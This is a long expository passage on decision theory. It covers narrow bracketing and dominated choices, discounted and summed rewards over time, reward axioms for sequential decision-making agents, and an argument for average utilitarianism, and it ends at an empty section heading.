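An agent who adds nonlinear values of separate payments misranks outcomes even when they are certain. If v is the square root, for example, one payment of £100 scores 10 and four payments of £25 score 20, so the agent would pay to have the £100 divided. It would even swap the £100 for four payments of £6.26, which score just over 10, losing almost £75. If v were the square, the agent would instead pay to have separate payments combined.

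We can avoid the conflict by dropping either premise. Someone who can't save and spends each payment on that day's food may prefer four payments of £25 to one of £100, and adding square roots is then coherent. But this person must be willing to pay to have the £100 split up, and someone who will put all the money in one account can't use this defence.

An agent who cares only about the total can use the square root of the total as its utility instead of adding up the utilities of separate payments. The drawback is that the value of a payment then depends on how much the agent already has. A payment of £25 adds 5 to the utility of someone with nothing, but only 1.34 to the utility of someone who already has £75.

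An agent who keeps both premises must value money linearly and ignore risk. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz describes a startup with a 20% chance of paying back an investment tenfold and an 80% chance of losing it. The expected return is twice the stake, so an agent with linear utility would invest everything, then reinvest all the proceeds whenever a similar startup came along. It would avoid bankruptcy after ten rounds only if all ten startups succeeded, which has a probability of about one in ten million.

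### Deciding one thing at a time

Adding utilities is attractive because it lets an agent make each decision without thinking about the others. Suppose several decisions each lead to one payment, and the choice in one doesn't affect the options or payments in another. If the utility of a history is the sum of v(x) for each payment x, then expected utility is the sum of the expected values of v(x), even if the payments are correlated. Each decision affects only one term of that sum, so making the best choice in each decision separately gives the best combination.

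A nonlinear utility of the total generally doesn't allow this. Suppose someone's utility is the square root of their total money, and they can have £16 for certain or an even chance of £36. If they have no other money, the £16 has a utility of 4 and the gamble has an expected utility of 3, so they should take the £16. If another decision has already brought them £100, they should gamble, because the sure payment gives √116, or about 10.77, while the gamble gives the average of √100 and √136, or about 10.83.

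Economists say that people bracket narrowly when they evaluate each decision separately, and broadly when they consider the decisions together. *Narrow Bracketing in Effort Choices* proves that we can never tell from someone's choices which way they bracket if and only if their preferences are additive, meaning that U(X + Y) = U(X) + U(Y) for all bundles X and Y.

An agent that applies v to one decision at a time makes the same choices as one that adds v across all the payments. If it cares about the total payment instead, and v isn't linear, it risks choosing a combination that is worse by any standard than another it could have chosen.

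### The 1981 experiment

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to imagine facing two decisions at once and told them to read both before choosing.

| Decision | Option | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| First | A: a sure gain of $240 | 84% |
| First | B: a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, otherwise nothing | 16% |
| Second | C: a sure loss of $750 | 13% |
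| Second | D: a 75% chance of losing $1,000, otherwise nothing | 87% |

Most people chose A and D, while very few chose B and C. We can compare these pairs by adding each pair's sure amount to both outcomes of its gamble.

| Pair | With probability 25% | With probability 75% | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 240 + 0 = gain of $240 | 240 − 1,000 = loss of $760 | 73% |
| B and C | 1,000 − 750 = gain of $250 | 0 − 750 = loss of $750 | 3% |

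Choosing A and D is dominated by choosing B and C, which gives the same chances of a good and a bad result but makes each result $10 better. Someone who chose B and C could still end up with less than A and D would have given them, but their chance of reaching any given total is at least as high. When Tversky and Kahneman offered 86 people a direct choice between the two combined gambles, all of them chose the better one.

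The pattern also appeared when real money was at stake. In another version, 126 people saw amounts 50 times smaller and knew that one in ten of them would play for money. A third decision, which offered only gains, ensured that nobody would lose overall. Still, 60% of people chose A and D, while 6% chose B and C.

Tversky and Kahneman explained the choices with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point rather than as levels of total wealth. Each extra dollar matters less as a gain or a loss grows, so people tend to be cautious about gains and to take risks to avoid losses. People also give moderate and high probabilities too little weight, which makes both tendencies stronger.

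An agent makes the same mistake if it scores a gain of x as √x and a loss of x as −√x, then adds the scores. A scores 15.5, B's expected score is 7.9, C scores −27.4, and D's expected score is −23.7. A and D total −8.2, and B and C total −19.5, so the agent strongly prefers A and D, the dominated pair.

### Rabin and Weizsäcker's theorem

Agents who avoid risk everywhere can make the same kind of mistake. Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009) proved in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* that a narrow bracketer will choose a dominated combination in some pair of simple, independent decisions unless their absolute risk aversion is constant.

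The proof uses certainty equivalents and risk premiums. A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure amount that the agent considers exactly as good as the gamble. Its risk premium is its expected value minus its certainty equivalent, which is how much the agent would give up on average to avoid the risk. Absolute risk aversion is constant if adding the same amount to every outcome of a gamble never changes its risk premium.

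Suppose an agent values money by its square root. An even chance of £0 or £100 has an expected value of £50 but a certainty equivalent of £25, so its risk premium is £25. If we add £300 to both results, the expected value becomes £350 and the certainty equivalent about £348.20, so the risk premium falls to about £1.80.

- £26 for certain, or an even chance of £0 or £100. The agent takes the £26.
- £348 for certain, or an even chance of £300 or £400. The agent takes the gamble.

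Together, these choices give an even chance of £326 or £426. The opposite choices would have given an even chance of £348 or £448, which is £22 more in either case. The agent paid a lot to avoid a risk in one decision, then accepted an identical risk in the other in return for very little.

The general argument has the same steps. Let L be a gamble with mean m and premium π, and suppose that adding k to every result lowers the premium to π′. The agent will give up L for a sure amount slightly above m − π, but will keep L + k rather than accept a sure amount slightly below m + k − π′. These choices give it a total of about L + m + k − π. The opposite choices would have given about L + m + k − π′, so its loss can be arbitrarily close to π − π′. The argument requires only that the agent can compare all gambles, prefers more money and has a certainty equivalent for each gamble; the agent doesn't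 have to maximise expected utility.

A trader could exploit such an agent. Suppose the agent has £348 and a ticket that pays £100 if a coin lands heads. The trader buys the ticket for £26 and separately, for £348, sells the agent a promise to pay £400 on heads and £300 on tails. The agent accepts both deals. The trader can use the ticket to cover the extra £100 on heads, so he makes £22 however the coin lands. Schwarz points out that an agent who foresees a series of trades can sometimes avoid being exploited. Foresight would protect this agent only if the agent also added the two trades together before judging them.

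Rabin and Weizsäcker also considered agents who give weight to both the utility of the total and the sum of the separate utilities. If the utility function doesn't have constant absolute risk aversion, any positive weight on the sum allows dominated choices in some pair of decisions.

### Why exponential utility is an exception

Under expected utility, only linear and exponential functions have constant absolute risk aversion. An exponential utility function has the form u(x) = −e^(−rx), where a larger r means more caution. If the payments X and Y are independent, the expected utility of their total is

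E[−e^(−r(X + Y))] = −E[e^(−rX)] · E[e^(−rY)].

Both expectations on the right are positive, so the agent maximises expected utility by minimising each one, which it can do in each decision separately. The certainty equivalent of a combination of independent gambles is also the sum of their individual certainty equivalents, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

Exponential utility doesn't justify adding the utilities of separate payments, because those utilities multiply. An agent who added them would still pay to have £100 divided into four payments. That choice affects all the payments at once, so the agent can't split it into separate decisions.

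The exception also depends on independence. Suppose one bet wins £110 on heads and loses £100 on tails, and another on the same toss does the reverse. A cautious agent who considers each bet alone may refuse both, although accepting both guarantees £10. Rabin and Weizsäcker relate cases like this to a theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti about sets of bets that guarantee a loss. The theorem implies that any narrow bracketer who isn't neutral towards risk will choose a dominated combination in some series of correlated gambles.

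| Utility of the total | Separate choices among independent gambles | Separate choices among correlated gambles |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Never dominated | Never dominated |
| Exponential | Never dominated | Sometimes dominated |
| Any other increasing function | Sometimes dominated | Sometimes dominated |

Ke and Zhang (2026), in *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk*, examine a more careful way of adding, in which an agent groups sources of income into brackets, finds the certainty equivalent of each bracket's total and adds these amounts. A certain payment of £100 then counts the same as four certain payments of £25, so the agent has no reason to pay to have it split.

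However, dividing a risk still changes its value to the agent. Suppose two independent sources each give an even chance of £0 or £100, and an agent with square-root utility puts each source in its own bracket. Each is worth £25 to the agent, for a sum of £50. Now suppose a single source gives the same chances of each total, which are 25% for £200, 50% for £100 and 25% for nothing. It would be worth about £73, so the agent would give up almost £23 to have the same risk come from one source.

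Ke and Zhang prove that such an agent always respects dominance only if it effectively evaluates the total by expected utility, as if everything were in one bracket. Separate brackets are also safe if all sources are independent and the agent uses the same exponential or linear function in each. They also show that merging brackets makes dominance easier to satisfy, so an agent can lower its risk of these mistakes by considering more of its decisions together, even if it can't consider all of them.

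### Experiments since 1981

Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with 190 people in London, mostly students. The small-stakes versions used a sure gain of £2.40, a sure loss of £7.50 and gambles over £10. The researchers told participants a day in advance that they would receive £22 for taking part, so that losing money would feel more like losing their own.

| Version | People | A and D | B and C |
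|---|---|---|---|
| Small stakes, real money | 53 | 28% | 11% |
| Small stakes, hypothetical | 44 | 34% | 9% |
| Stakes 100 times larger, hypothetical | 48 | 54% | 8% |
| Small stakes, real money, combined options | 45 | 0% | 38% |

In the last version, people chose among the four possible pairs with the payoffs already added up, and nobody chose the dominated pair. The fall from 28% to 0% is strong evidence that presenting the choices separately caused the mistake, since the available totals were the same.

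The researchers also surveyed the general US population using hypothetical payoffs. With Tversky and Kahneman's original amounts, 66% of respondents chose the dominated pair when they saw two decisions, and 6% did when they saw the combined options.

In one of three new problems, people chose between $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,100. They also chose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Half of them took the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give an even chance of $500 or $1,500. The opposite choices would have given an even chance of $500 or $1,600.

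Narrow bracketing doesn't explain every dominated choice in the survey. In another of the new problems, 29% of respondents chose the dominated pair even when they saw the options combined, and Rabin and Weizsäcker had no good explanation for this.

They estimated that people made about 89% of the survey decisions with narrow brackets. The estimate assumes that everyone has the same preferences, which is unlikely. But in the two parts of the survey that allowed a more general test, broad bracketers could account for at most 33% of choices, whatever their mix of preferences, as long as they all preferred more money to less. People who were better at mathematics were not significantly less likely to choose dominated pairs, so difficulty with the arithmetic is probably not the main cause.

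These experiments can show that someone isn't a broad bracketer. But Ellis and Freeman (2020) point out in *Revealing Choice Bracketing* that the experiments can't show that someone is a narrow one. Any combination of choices is consistent with narrow bracketing under some preferences. For instance, a person who takes both sure amounts might be a cautious narrow bracketer or a cautious broad one.

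Ellis and Freeman designed experiments that could refute either model. They divided each decision into parts, let people choose from a range of affordable combinations in each part, and paid them according to the sum of their choices. They also used the same part in several decisions. A narrow bracketer should make the same choice in that part regardless of the other parts, while a broad bracketer should choose the best available total. In one experiment, people divided money between investments, and in another they divided it between other people. In a third, they shopped for fictitious goods whose value the researchers had fixed, so the researchers didn't need to infer anyone's preferences.

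In *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, Ellis and Freeman (2024) found that 40% to 43% of people were consistent with narrow bracketing and 0% to 16% with broad bracketing, depending on the experiment. At least two fifths therefore fitted neither model. Ellis and Freeman also classified people by the model that best described them, adjusting for how much behaviour each model allows. They classified 74% as narrow bracketers, 13% as broad bracketers and 6% as in between. The small intermediate group suggests that most people who fail to combine decisions ignore the other decisions altogether, rather than giving them too little weight.

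### Separate evaluation as an approximation

One objection is that nobody can evaluate whole histories. Tversky and Kahneman accept that using the most obvious framing of a decision is sometimes justified, because finding others takes effort. They also note that practical problems such as choosing investments are too complex to combine without computational aids. The loss from a dominated choice can also be small, as when choosing A and D instead of B and C costs only $10, which might not be worth the trouble of checking.

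Agents can often ignore other payments without much loss because a smooth utility function is almost linear over small ranges. If someone has wealth W, another small payment y reduces the value of a small payment x by a fraction of roughly r · y, where r = −u″(W)/u′(W) is the person's absolute risk aversion. If utility is the square root of wealth, r is 1/(2W). At a wealth of £100,000, another £100 reduces the value of a small payment by about 0.05%, which the person can safely ignore, but another £100,000 reduces it by 29%.

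This approximation supports valuing small payments in proportion to their size, but not applying a steep curve to each one. Someone with £100,000 whose utility is the square root of their total wealth should value an even chance of £0 or £100 at about £49.99. An agent who takes the square root of the payment alone values it at £25. Ke and Zhang mention Rabin's related argument that an expected-utility maximiser who refuses modest gambles at a wide range of wealth levels must be implausibly cautious about large ones. The near-linearity of utility therefore can't justify being very cautious about small gambles.

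Small decisions can also add up to a large one. Suppose the person with £100,000 can take 1,000 bets, each with an even chance of winning £110 or losing £100. Taken alone, each bet is worth almost its expected value of £5. If the bets depend on separate coin tosses, accepting all of them gives an expected gain of £5,000 and only about a 7% chance of an overall loss. But if they all depend on the same toss, the person will either win £110,000 or lose everything. With square-root utility, that gamble is as bad as losing £47,500 for certain. Someone who evaluates the bets separately would accept them in both cases.

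Reinvestment creates a similar problem. In an exercise, Schwarz considers an investor who receives £100,000 a year for ten years and puts each payment into a different startup like the one described earlier, without reinvesting any profits. The investor has about an 89% chance of at least one success, which is enough to match the £1 million they would have if they had kept the money in a bank at no interest. An investor who instead stakes everything on each startup in turn will almost certainly go bankrupt. Each startup has a 20% chance of success in both cases, but the second investor's decisions are not separate, because the result of one determines the stake in the next.

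Agents can therefore combine only the decisions that share a large risk or change one another's stakes, rather than evaluating every event alone or evaluating whole histories. In most of the experiments, adding up the payoffs of just two decisions removed almost all the dominated choices.

The number of events doesn't determine whether an agent can safely evaluate them separately. For the person who mainly wants one good day, separate evaluation fails badly with only two events. Someone with substantial savings can evaluate hundreds of small, independent payments separately and lose almost nothing.

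## Rewards summed over time and the utility of a whole history

Economists and designers of artificial agents often divide a history into periods, give each period a value and add the values. All the periods belong to one history, so this is a sum within one world. The sum represents an agent's preferences only if those preferences have a special structure, which several theorems describe exactly.

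### The discounted sum

The standard formula gives later periods less weight. If a person consumes c₁ in the first period, c₂ in the second and so on, the value of the whole stream is

U = v(c₁) + δ · v(c₂) + δ² · v(c₃) + …

The function v assigns a value to a single period, and the discount factor δ is a positive number, usually below 1. If δ is 0.9, a pleasure that would add 10 today adds 9 if it comes tomorrow and 8.1 the day after that.

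Paul Samuelson published this model in 1937. Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, agrees that Samuelson's paper founded the theory of discounted utility, but argues that he was mainly trying to measure utility. Samuelson's formula adds the values of the periods, so it needs a numerical scale for each one. *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, another page on the HET Website, contrasts this with the economist Tjalling Koopmans's approach of starting with a ranking of whole streams. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, showed that a few simple assumptions about an infinite future imply impatience (a preference for having good things sooner), at least for broad classes of streams.

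Discounting helps compare futures that never end. A value of 1 in every period and a value of 2 in every period both add up to infinity, so a plain sum can't rank them. With a discount factor of 0.9, the totals are 10 and 20.

A discount factor can also represent a probability, as Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999) explain in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*. Suppose a robot has a 10% chance of breaking down after each period, and each period in which it works is worth 1. It reaches the third period with probability 0.81, so that period adds 0.81 to the expected total. The weights here come from averaging over histories of different lengths, but we still have to add the values of the periods within each history. Adding gives the wrong result for the person who mainly wants one good day and values one at 8 and two at 10. If a good first day is certain and a good second day follows with probability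 0.9, their expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 = 9.8. Weighting the second day by 0.9 and adding would give 8 + 0.9 × 8 = 15.2.

### Where a constant discount factor comes from

Suppose someone prefers one stream to another. We push both streams one day into the future and put the same new day in front of each. The person's preferences are stationary if this never changes which stream they prefer. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* states that strongly separable and stationary preferences lead to the discounted sum. We can derive this from Debreu's theorem, assuming that its conditions hold:

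1. Strong separability gives each day its own subvalue function, so V₁(x₁) + … + Vₙ(xₙ) ranks streams of n days.
2. Among streams with the same last day, V₁(x₁) + … + Vₙ₋₁(xₙ₋₁) determines the ranking.
3. Now move the days that differ one place later, with a shared first day in front. V₂(x₁) + … + Vₙ(xₙ₋₁) determines the new ranking, which stationarity requires to be the same as the old one.
4. Additive representations of one ranking differ only in their zeros and their shared unit. Each day's subvalue function is therefore δ times the previous day's, plus a constant that we can ignore, with the same δ throughout.
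5. It follows that V₂ = δV₁, V₃ = δ²V₁, and so on.

Separability alone would allow a person to care about Tuesdays in one way and Wednesdays in another. Stationarity links the days together.

The resulting formula can't represent a preference for steadiness. Consider four streams of pleasure from an exercise in the textbook, each containing the same nine amounts:

- Rising: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9
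- Falling: 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1
- Jagged, starting low: 1, 9, 2, 8, 3, 7, 4, 6, 5
- Jagged, starting high: 9, 1, 8, 2, 7, 3, 6, 4, 5

Someone who dislikes sudden changes might prefer the rising stream to the jagged one that starts low, and the falling stream to the jagged one that starts high. If more pleasure is always better, no discounted sum matches both preferences. Of all the ways to arrange the nine days, the rising order has the lowest sum when δ is below 1 and the falling order has the lowest when δ is above 1, while every order has the same sum when δ is exactly 1.

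One argument for stationarity is that it prevents people from disagreeing with their future selves. Suppose someone prefers 10 units of pleasure today to 11 tomorrow, but prefers 11 units in five days to 10 in four. If they still prefer 10 units today to 11 tomorrow when the fourth day comes, they will take the 10 units and abandon their earlier plan. Schwarz calls this time inconsistency and notes that it is common. For example, people plan to exercise and eat well in the future but choose burgers and television today.

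### Wine now and then

Some violations of stationarity look reasonable. Schwarz gives the example of someone who likes a glass of wine now and then, but not every day. To illustrate, we could add 3 to this person's utility for each day with wine and subtract 5 for each wine day that comes right after another.

| Stream | Utility |
|---|---|
| Wine, none | 3 |
| None, none | 0 |
| Wine, wine, none | 1 |
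| Wine, none, none | 3 |

The person prefers "wine, none" to "none, none". If we add a day with wine to the start of both streams, the person prefers "wine, none, none" to "wine, wine, none", so their preferences aren't stationary. The preferences aren't separable either, because whether wine on a given day improves the stream depends on the days just before and after it.

This person doesn't have to disagree with their future self. On Monday, they plan to have wine that evening and none on Tuesday. On Tuesday, having had wine the day before, they still want none. Preferences can therefore be time-consistent without being stationary.

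In another exercise, Schwarz redescribes each day to record whether the person has wine and whether they had any the day before. We can now assign a subvalue of 3 to wine after a day without it, −2 to wine after a day with it, and 0 to a day without wine. These add up to the utilities in the table. The reversal also disappears, because we can no longer put a day with wine in front of a stream whose first entry records no wine the day before.

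But the new entries can't vary independently. Having wine today changes the description of tomorrow, so someone deciding whether to open a bottle can't look only at today's subvalue. If they will have wine tomorrow anyway, a glass today adds 3 but lowers tomorrow's subvalue from 3 to −2.

### Rewards in sequential decisions

The theory of sequential decisions examines sums over time in more detail. An agent in one state takes an action and moves to another state, perhaps at random. Each such step is a transition, and a history is a sequence of transitions. The process has the Markov property if the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

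A reward is a number attached to a single transition. In the most common model, called a Markov decision process, the utility of a history is the sum of its rewards, sometimes discounted. Boutilier and colleagues illustrate this with an office robot that receives a reward of 10 at every stage when no mail is waiting and it isn't carrying any. In one history of six stages, mail arrives after the first stage and the robot delivers it by the last. The rewards total 20, or 16 after subtracting 1 for each of the four actions the robot takes to collect and deliver the mail.

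The Markov property is about what will happen, so an agent's preferences can still depend on the past even in a world that is easy to predict from its present state. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) worked out which preferences among gambles over histories a sum of rewards can represent. They needed different axioms from those in the earlier theorems of Debreu and Fishburn, which require every combination of parts to be possible. Most combinations of transitions are impossible, because each transition must start in the state where the last one ended.

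### A reward and a multiplier

Memorylessness is the weaker of two axioms they consider. It requires that the ranking of two gambles over the future that start from the same state be the same whatever history led to that state. Memorylessness resembles stationarity, but it applies to gambles. The wine drinker violates it unless the state records whether they had wine the day before.

Adding memorylessness to the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms doesn't produce a plain sum. It gives each transition t two numbers, a reward r(t) and a positive multiplier m(t). The utility of a history that starts with t and continues with h is

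u(t, then h) = r(t) + m(t) · u(h),

where the empty history has utility 0. As with utility independence, preferences among gambles on h are the same with or without t in front, so t can change only the zero and unit of h's utility. The reward is the change of zero, and the multiplier is the change of unit.

The person who mainly wants one good day satisfies this axiom. Suppose that a history can also stop after one day, and that a missing day is no better or worse than a bad one. A good day then has a reward of 8 and a multiplier of 1/4, while a bad day has a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 1. Two good days have a utility of 8 + 1/4 × 8 = 10. For the climber, a good day has a reward of 2 and a multiplier of 4, so two good days have a utility of 2 + 4 × 2 = 10.

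Memorylessness can also determine how someone who discounts should gamble. Suppose that a discounted sum V, with δ below 1, ranks riskless streams under Debreu's conditions. Putting the same first day before every stream multiplies the value of what follows by δ and adds a constant that depends on that day. The ranking of gambles must stay the same whichever constant we add, so the person's utility must be a linear or exponential function of V. Discounting rules out exponential functions, because multiplying by δ shrinks all the differences in V, and this changes an exponential agent's attitude to risk. Utility must therefore be V itself, up to the choice of zero and unit. Without discounting, the differences don't shrink, so exponential functions remain possible. Epstein (1983) had already extended Koopmans's postulates to gambles and obtained stronger results about the form of utility and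 impatience than riskless streams allow.

### The additivity axiom

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh get a plain sum by replacing memorylessness with a stronger axiom they call additivity. Suppose two gambles share the same history on heads but continue it differently, and also lead to different results on tails. Under additivity, replacing the shared history with another that ends in the same state must not change the ranking of the gambles.

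Memorylessness covers only the case where the results on tails are the same. If they can differ, the axiom becomes a condition on the size of improvements. A better continuation must outweigh the same disadvantages on tails, whatever came before it.

The person who mainly wants one good day violates additivity. Suppose gamble X gives a good second day on heads and BB on tails. Gamble Y gives a bad second day on heads and, on tails, an even chance of GB or BB, which is worth 4.

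| First day on heads | Gamble X | Gamble Y |
|---|---|---|
| Good | (10 + 0)/2 = 5 | (8 + 4)/2 = 6 |
| Bad | (8 + 0)/2 = 4 | (0 + 4)/2 = 2 |

After a good first day, the better continuation adds only 2, which doesn't make up for the loss of 4 on tails. After a bad first day, it adds 8, which does make up for the loss. The person's ranking of X and Y therefore depends on whether the shared first day was good or bad.

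Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that an agent's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and additivity if and only if the sum of the rewards is a utility function for them. Two equivalent coin tosses show why every multiplier must be 1. The first gives a good day on heads and nothing on tails, and the second gives nothing on heads and a good day on tails. If we add a good day at the start of the heads branch in both, additivity requires the agent to remain indifferent. The first toss now gives two good days or none, and the second gives exactly one either way. This is the matched-odds test, which the person who mainly wants one good day fails because their expected utility is 5 for the first toss and 8 for the second.

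They admit that the axiom is hard to interpret and suggest checking one of its consequences instead. If some parts of a history are already fixed, an agent with additive preferences can ignore them and choose the best option for each remaining part separately. But an agent can pass this check without having additive preferences. If each day can only be good or bad, the person who mainly wants one good day passes, because whatever one day is like, they want the other to be good.

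### Temporal indifference

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that maximising the expected sum of a reward signal can capture everything we mean by goals and purposes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) identifies the preferences for which this holds. It adds one axiom, temporal γ-indifference, to those of von Neumann and Morgenstern. The axiom requires each transition t to have a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, such that for any two continuations A and B, the difference in utility between "t, then A" and "t, then B" is γ(t) times the difference between A and B.

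We can state this without mentioning utilities. The agent must be indifferent between two lotteries:

- "t, then A" with probability 1/(1 + γ), and B otherwise.
- "t, then B" with probability 1/(1 + γ), and A otherwise.

For the person who mainly wants one good day, a good day has γ = 1/4, so the probabilities are 80% and 20%. An 80% chance of GG and a 20% chance of a single bad day are together worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. An 80% chance of GB and a 20% chance of a single good day are together worth the same, 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 8 = 8, as the axiom requires.

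If γ is 1 for every transition, the lotteries have even odds. The agent then doesn't care which of two histories has t placed in front of it, even if t delays a much better history. Bowling and colleagues prove that this special case is equivalent to the additivity axiom, given the other four axioms. A constant γ below 1 gives ordinary discounting.

A sum of rewards with γ = 1 therefore can't represent the person who mainly wants one good day. Bowling and colleagues also count sums in which the discount depends on what happens, and these can represent that person because a good day can reduce the weight of everything after it to a quarter. The climber's multiplier of 4 is outside the range they allow, although they show that without an upper limit on γ, their axiom has the same effect as memorylessness.

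The axiom rules out preferences that an earlier event reverses, such as the wine drinker's. It also rules out the goal of choosing a different action in each of two states when it doesn't matter which action is chosen in which state. Under that goal, the better action in the second state depends on the choice made in the first. If the two actions are equally good considered alone, their values differ by zero, and multiplying zero by any factor cannot produce a preference.

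Some goals can't be represented by the expected value of any utility function, so they can't be represented by summed rewards either. Suppose an agent wants the highest possible expected income, as long as its expected safety score isn't negative. An option that breaks the safety limit on its own may become acceptable as part of a lottery that also includes a very safe option. The agent's ranking then depends on the other possible outcome, which violates independence.

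### Goals with different discount factors

Goals that can each be written as a discounted sum of rewards may not fit a single discounted sum when combined. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes an agent who values both work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, which the agent multiplies by 0.5 for each day of delay. A day of work is worth 0.3, which the agent multiplies by 0.9 for each day of delay. The value of a plan is the sum of these discounted values for all its days of work and play.

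| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then work every day | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and intends to start work tomorrow. If it re-evaluates its plans the next morning, it gets the same four numbers and plays again. If it repeats this every day, it follows the worst plan in the table.

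Pitis proves that no fixed way of combining such goals avoids the problem while meeting three plausible conditions. The agent must maximise expected utility, it must be indifferent between two options whenever they are equally good for every goal, and its ranking of plans must not change when the next day arrives. The first two conditions make the agent's overall value a weighted sum of the values for each goal. But after one day, the weight on future play has shrunk to 0.5 of its original size and the weight on future work to 0.9, so weights that started equal are now in the ratio 5 to 9. The ratio can stay the same only if the discount factors are equal.

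Letting the weights depend on the past solves this problem. If the agent multiplies each weight by that goal's discount factor, play has a weight of 0.5 on the second day and work has 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more first is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the agent keeps to its plan.

In this example, the agent needs to remember only how many days have passed. The value of a plan is still a sum of daily subvalues, since play adds 0.5 on the first day and 0.25 on the second, while work adds 0.3 and 0.27. The agent's preferences are separable but not stationary. If discount factors depend on what the agent does, as Pitis also allows, the agent must remember more than how many days have passed.

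Pitis has reservations about this solution because it lets the first day's preferences govern every later day. One proposed compromise gradually reduces the influence of older preferences but sacrifices some consistency.

### Rewards that depend on the past

If rewards may depend on the whole past, a sum is always available. Let the reward for each event be

u(history including the event) − u(history before the event).

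In the sum of these rewards, each intermediate utility is added once and subtracted once, so the total is the utility of the complete history minus the starting utility. For the person who mainly wants one good day, we can set the utility to 0 at the start, 8 after a good first day and 0 after a bad one.

| History | Reward for the first day | Reward for the second day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
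| GG | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| GB | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| BG | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| BB | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These totals are the person's utilities, so we can evaluate every gamble correctly by averaging them across possible histories. But the value of an event now depends on what came before it. A good second day is worth 8 after a bad first day and 2 after a good one, and we can't calculate either number without already knowing the utilities of the histories. The same method works for any utility function, so we learn nothing about an agent's preferences from the fact that such a sum exists.

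The past doesn't fully determine an event's reward either. If the person has preferences only among complete two-day histories, we can choose any utility for a half-finished one. If we give a good first day 5 instead of 8, a good second day then earns 5 and a bad one earns 3, so the totals are still 10 and 8. We could also set the utility of a half-finished history to the average utility of its possible continuations. The rewards for two good days are then the desirability of the first and the conditional desirability of the second.

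The construction also fits a special case that Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh describe, in which only the starting and final states matter. They compare chess, where players care about the final result, with gymnastics, where the whole performance counts. In cases like chess, the utility of a history is the value of its final state minus the value of its starting state. If we define the state of a gymnastics routine as everything the gymnast has done so far, the final state contains the entire performance, so the same formula applies.

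### How much of the past to record

Recording the whole past quickly becomes impractical. If each of ten days can be good or bad, there are 2,046 possible combinations of a day's result and the results before it, and each may need a different reward. Bowling and colleagues point out that an agent with limited memory may be unable to calculate these rewards.

A short summary of the history so far is often enough. If someone cares only about how many of the ten days are good, the summary is the number of good days so far, which is between 0 and 9 before any given day. Twenty rewards are then enough, one for a good day and one for a bad day at each count. The wine drinker needs to record only whether they had wine the day before.

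Boutilier and colleagues give similar examples for their office robot. Its users might want the lab tidy as soon as possible after 9:00, or want no mail to wait for more than ten minutes. If the state contains only the robot's location, the tidiness of the lab and whether mail is waiting, no simple combination of rewards for each stage can express these goals. Such a combination can express them if the state also includes the time of day and how long the mail has been waiting. They conclude that separability "is a property of a particular representation". The larger description doesn't change the users' wishes or the events in the office, but it has more states, which makes planning harder, and it makes the robot's actions more awkward to describe.

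Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, shows how to find the smallest record of the past that an agent's preferences require. The agent can record two histories the same way if they end in the same physical state, if it is indifferent between them whenever the same plan follows, and if both conditions still hold after any next step that is added to both histories. For example, an agent whose tastes depend on past consumption might need to remember only the strength of a habit, not the past consumption that produced it.

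Haskell uses recursive preferences, which don't require the agent to add up rewards. At each step, the agent combines what it consumes now with a single number that represents the uncertain future, and the rule for combining them may depend on the record. The model can therefore represent correlation aversion as well as habits. Haskell proves that, under suitable conditions, an agent can find its best plan by working backwards from the final period using only the physical state and the record.

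A good record therefore makes planning manageable, but the decisions still can't be made separately, because each choice also changes the record and with it the value of later events. The wine drinker deciding whether to have a glass today must count both the 3 it adds now and the 5 it would subtract from the value of a glass tomorrow.

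## Sums over people in one world and averages over possible worlds

We can divide a history by person as well as by day. Utilitarians do this when they value a world by the sum or average of its people's well-being. For a fixed number of people, the sum and the average rank worlds the same way. Because the people share one world, expected utility theory alone doesn't require us to add or average their utilities. Phil Goetz, a writer on the online forum LessWrong, argued that the theory still gives us a strong reason to average them.

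### Goetz's argument

In *Average utilitarianism must be correct?*, Goetz reasons roughly as follows:

1. A utility function u gives a number to one outcome. That number already allows for diminishing returns and for anything else the agent cares about within the outcome, including inequality.
2. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, a rational agent ranks lotteries by the average of u, weighted by probability.
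3. Such an agent doesn't care how utility is spread over possible futures. An even chance of 10 or 0 is as good as a certain 5. A 10% chance of 101, with 0 otherwise, has an expected utility of 10.1 and so is better than a certain 10.
4. Each possible future contains a possible future self, and these selves resemble the different people in a population. Choosing how to combine the utilities of possible selves is therefore the same type of ethical decision as choosing how to combine the utilities of different people.
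5. If averaging is right for possible selves, it is probably right for people too, so the value of a world is the average of its people's utilities.

A world in which one person has 101 and nine have 0 would then be better than a world in which all ten have 10. Goetz himself finds it shocking that equality would not matter. He claims only that anyone who accepts the theorem's axioms for lotteries but rejects them for people needs a reason, not that the theorem determines u. In the discussion below the post, he says that we must either become average utilitarians or stop defining rationality as maximising expected utility.

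### Possible selves do not share a world

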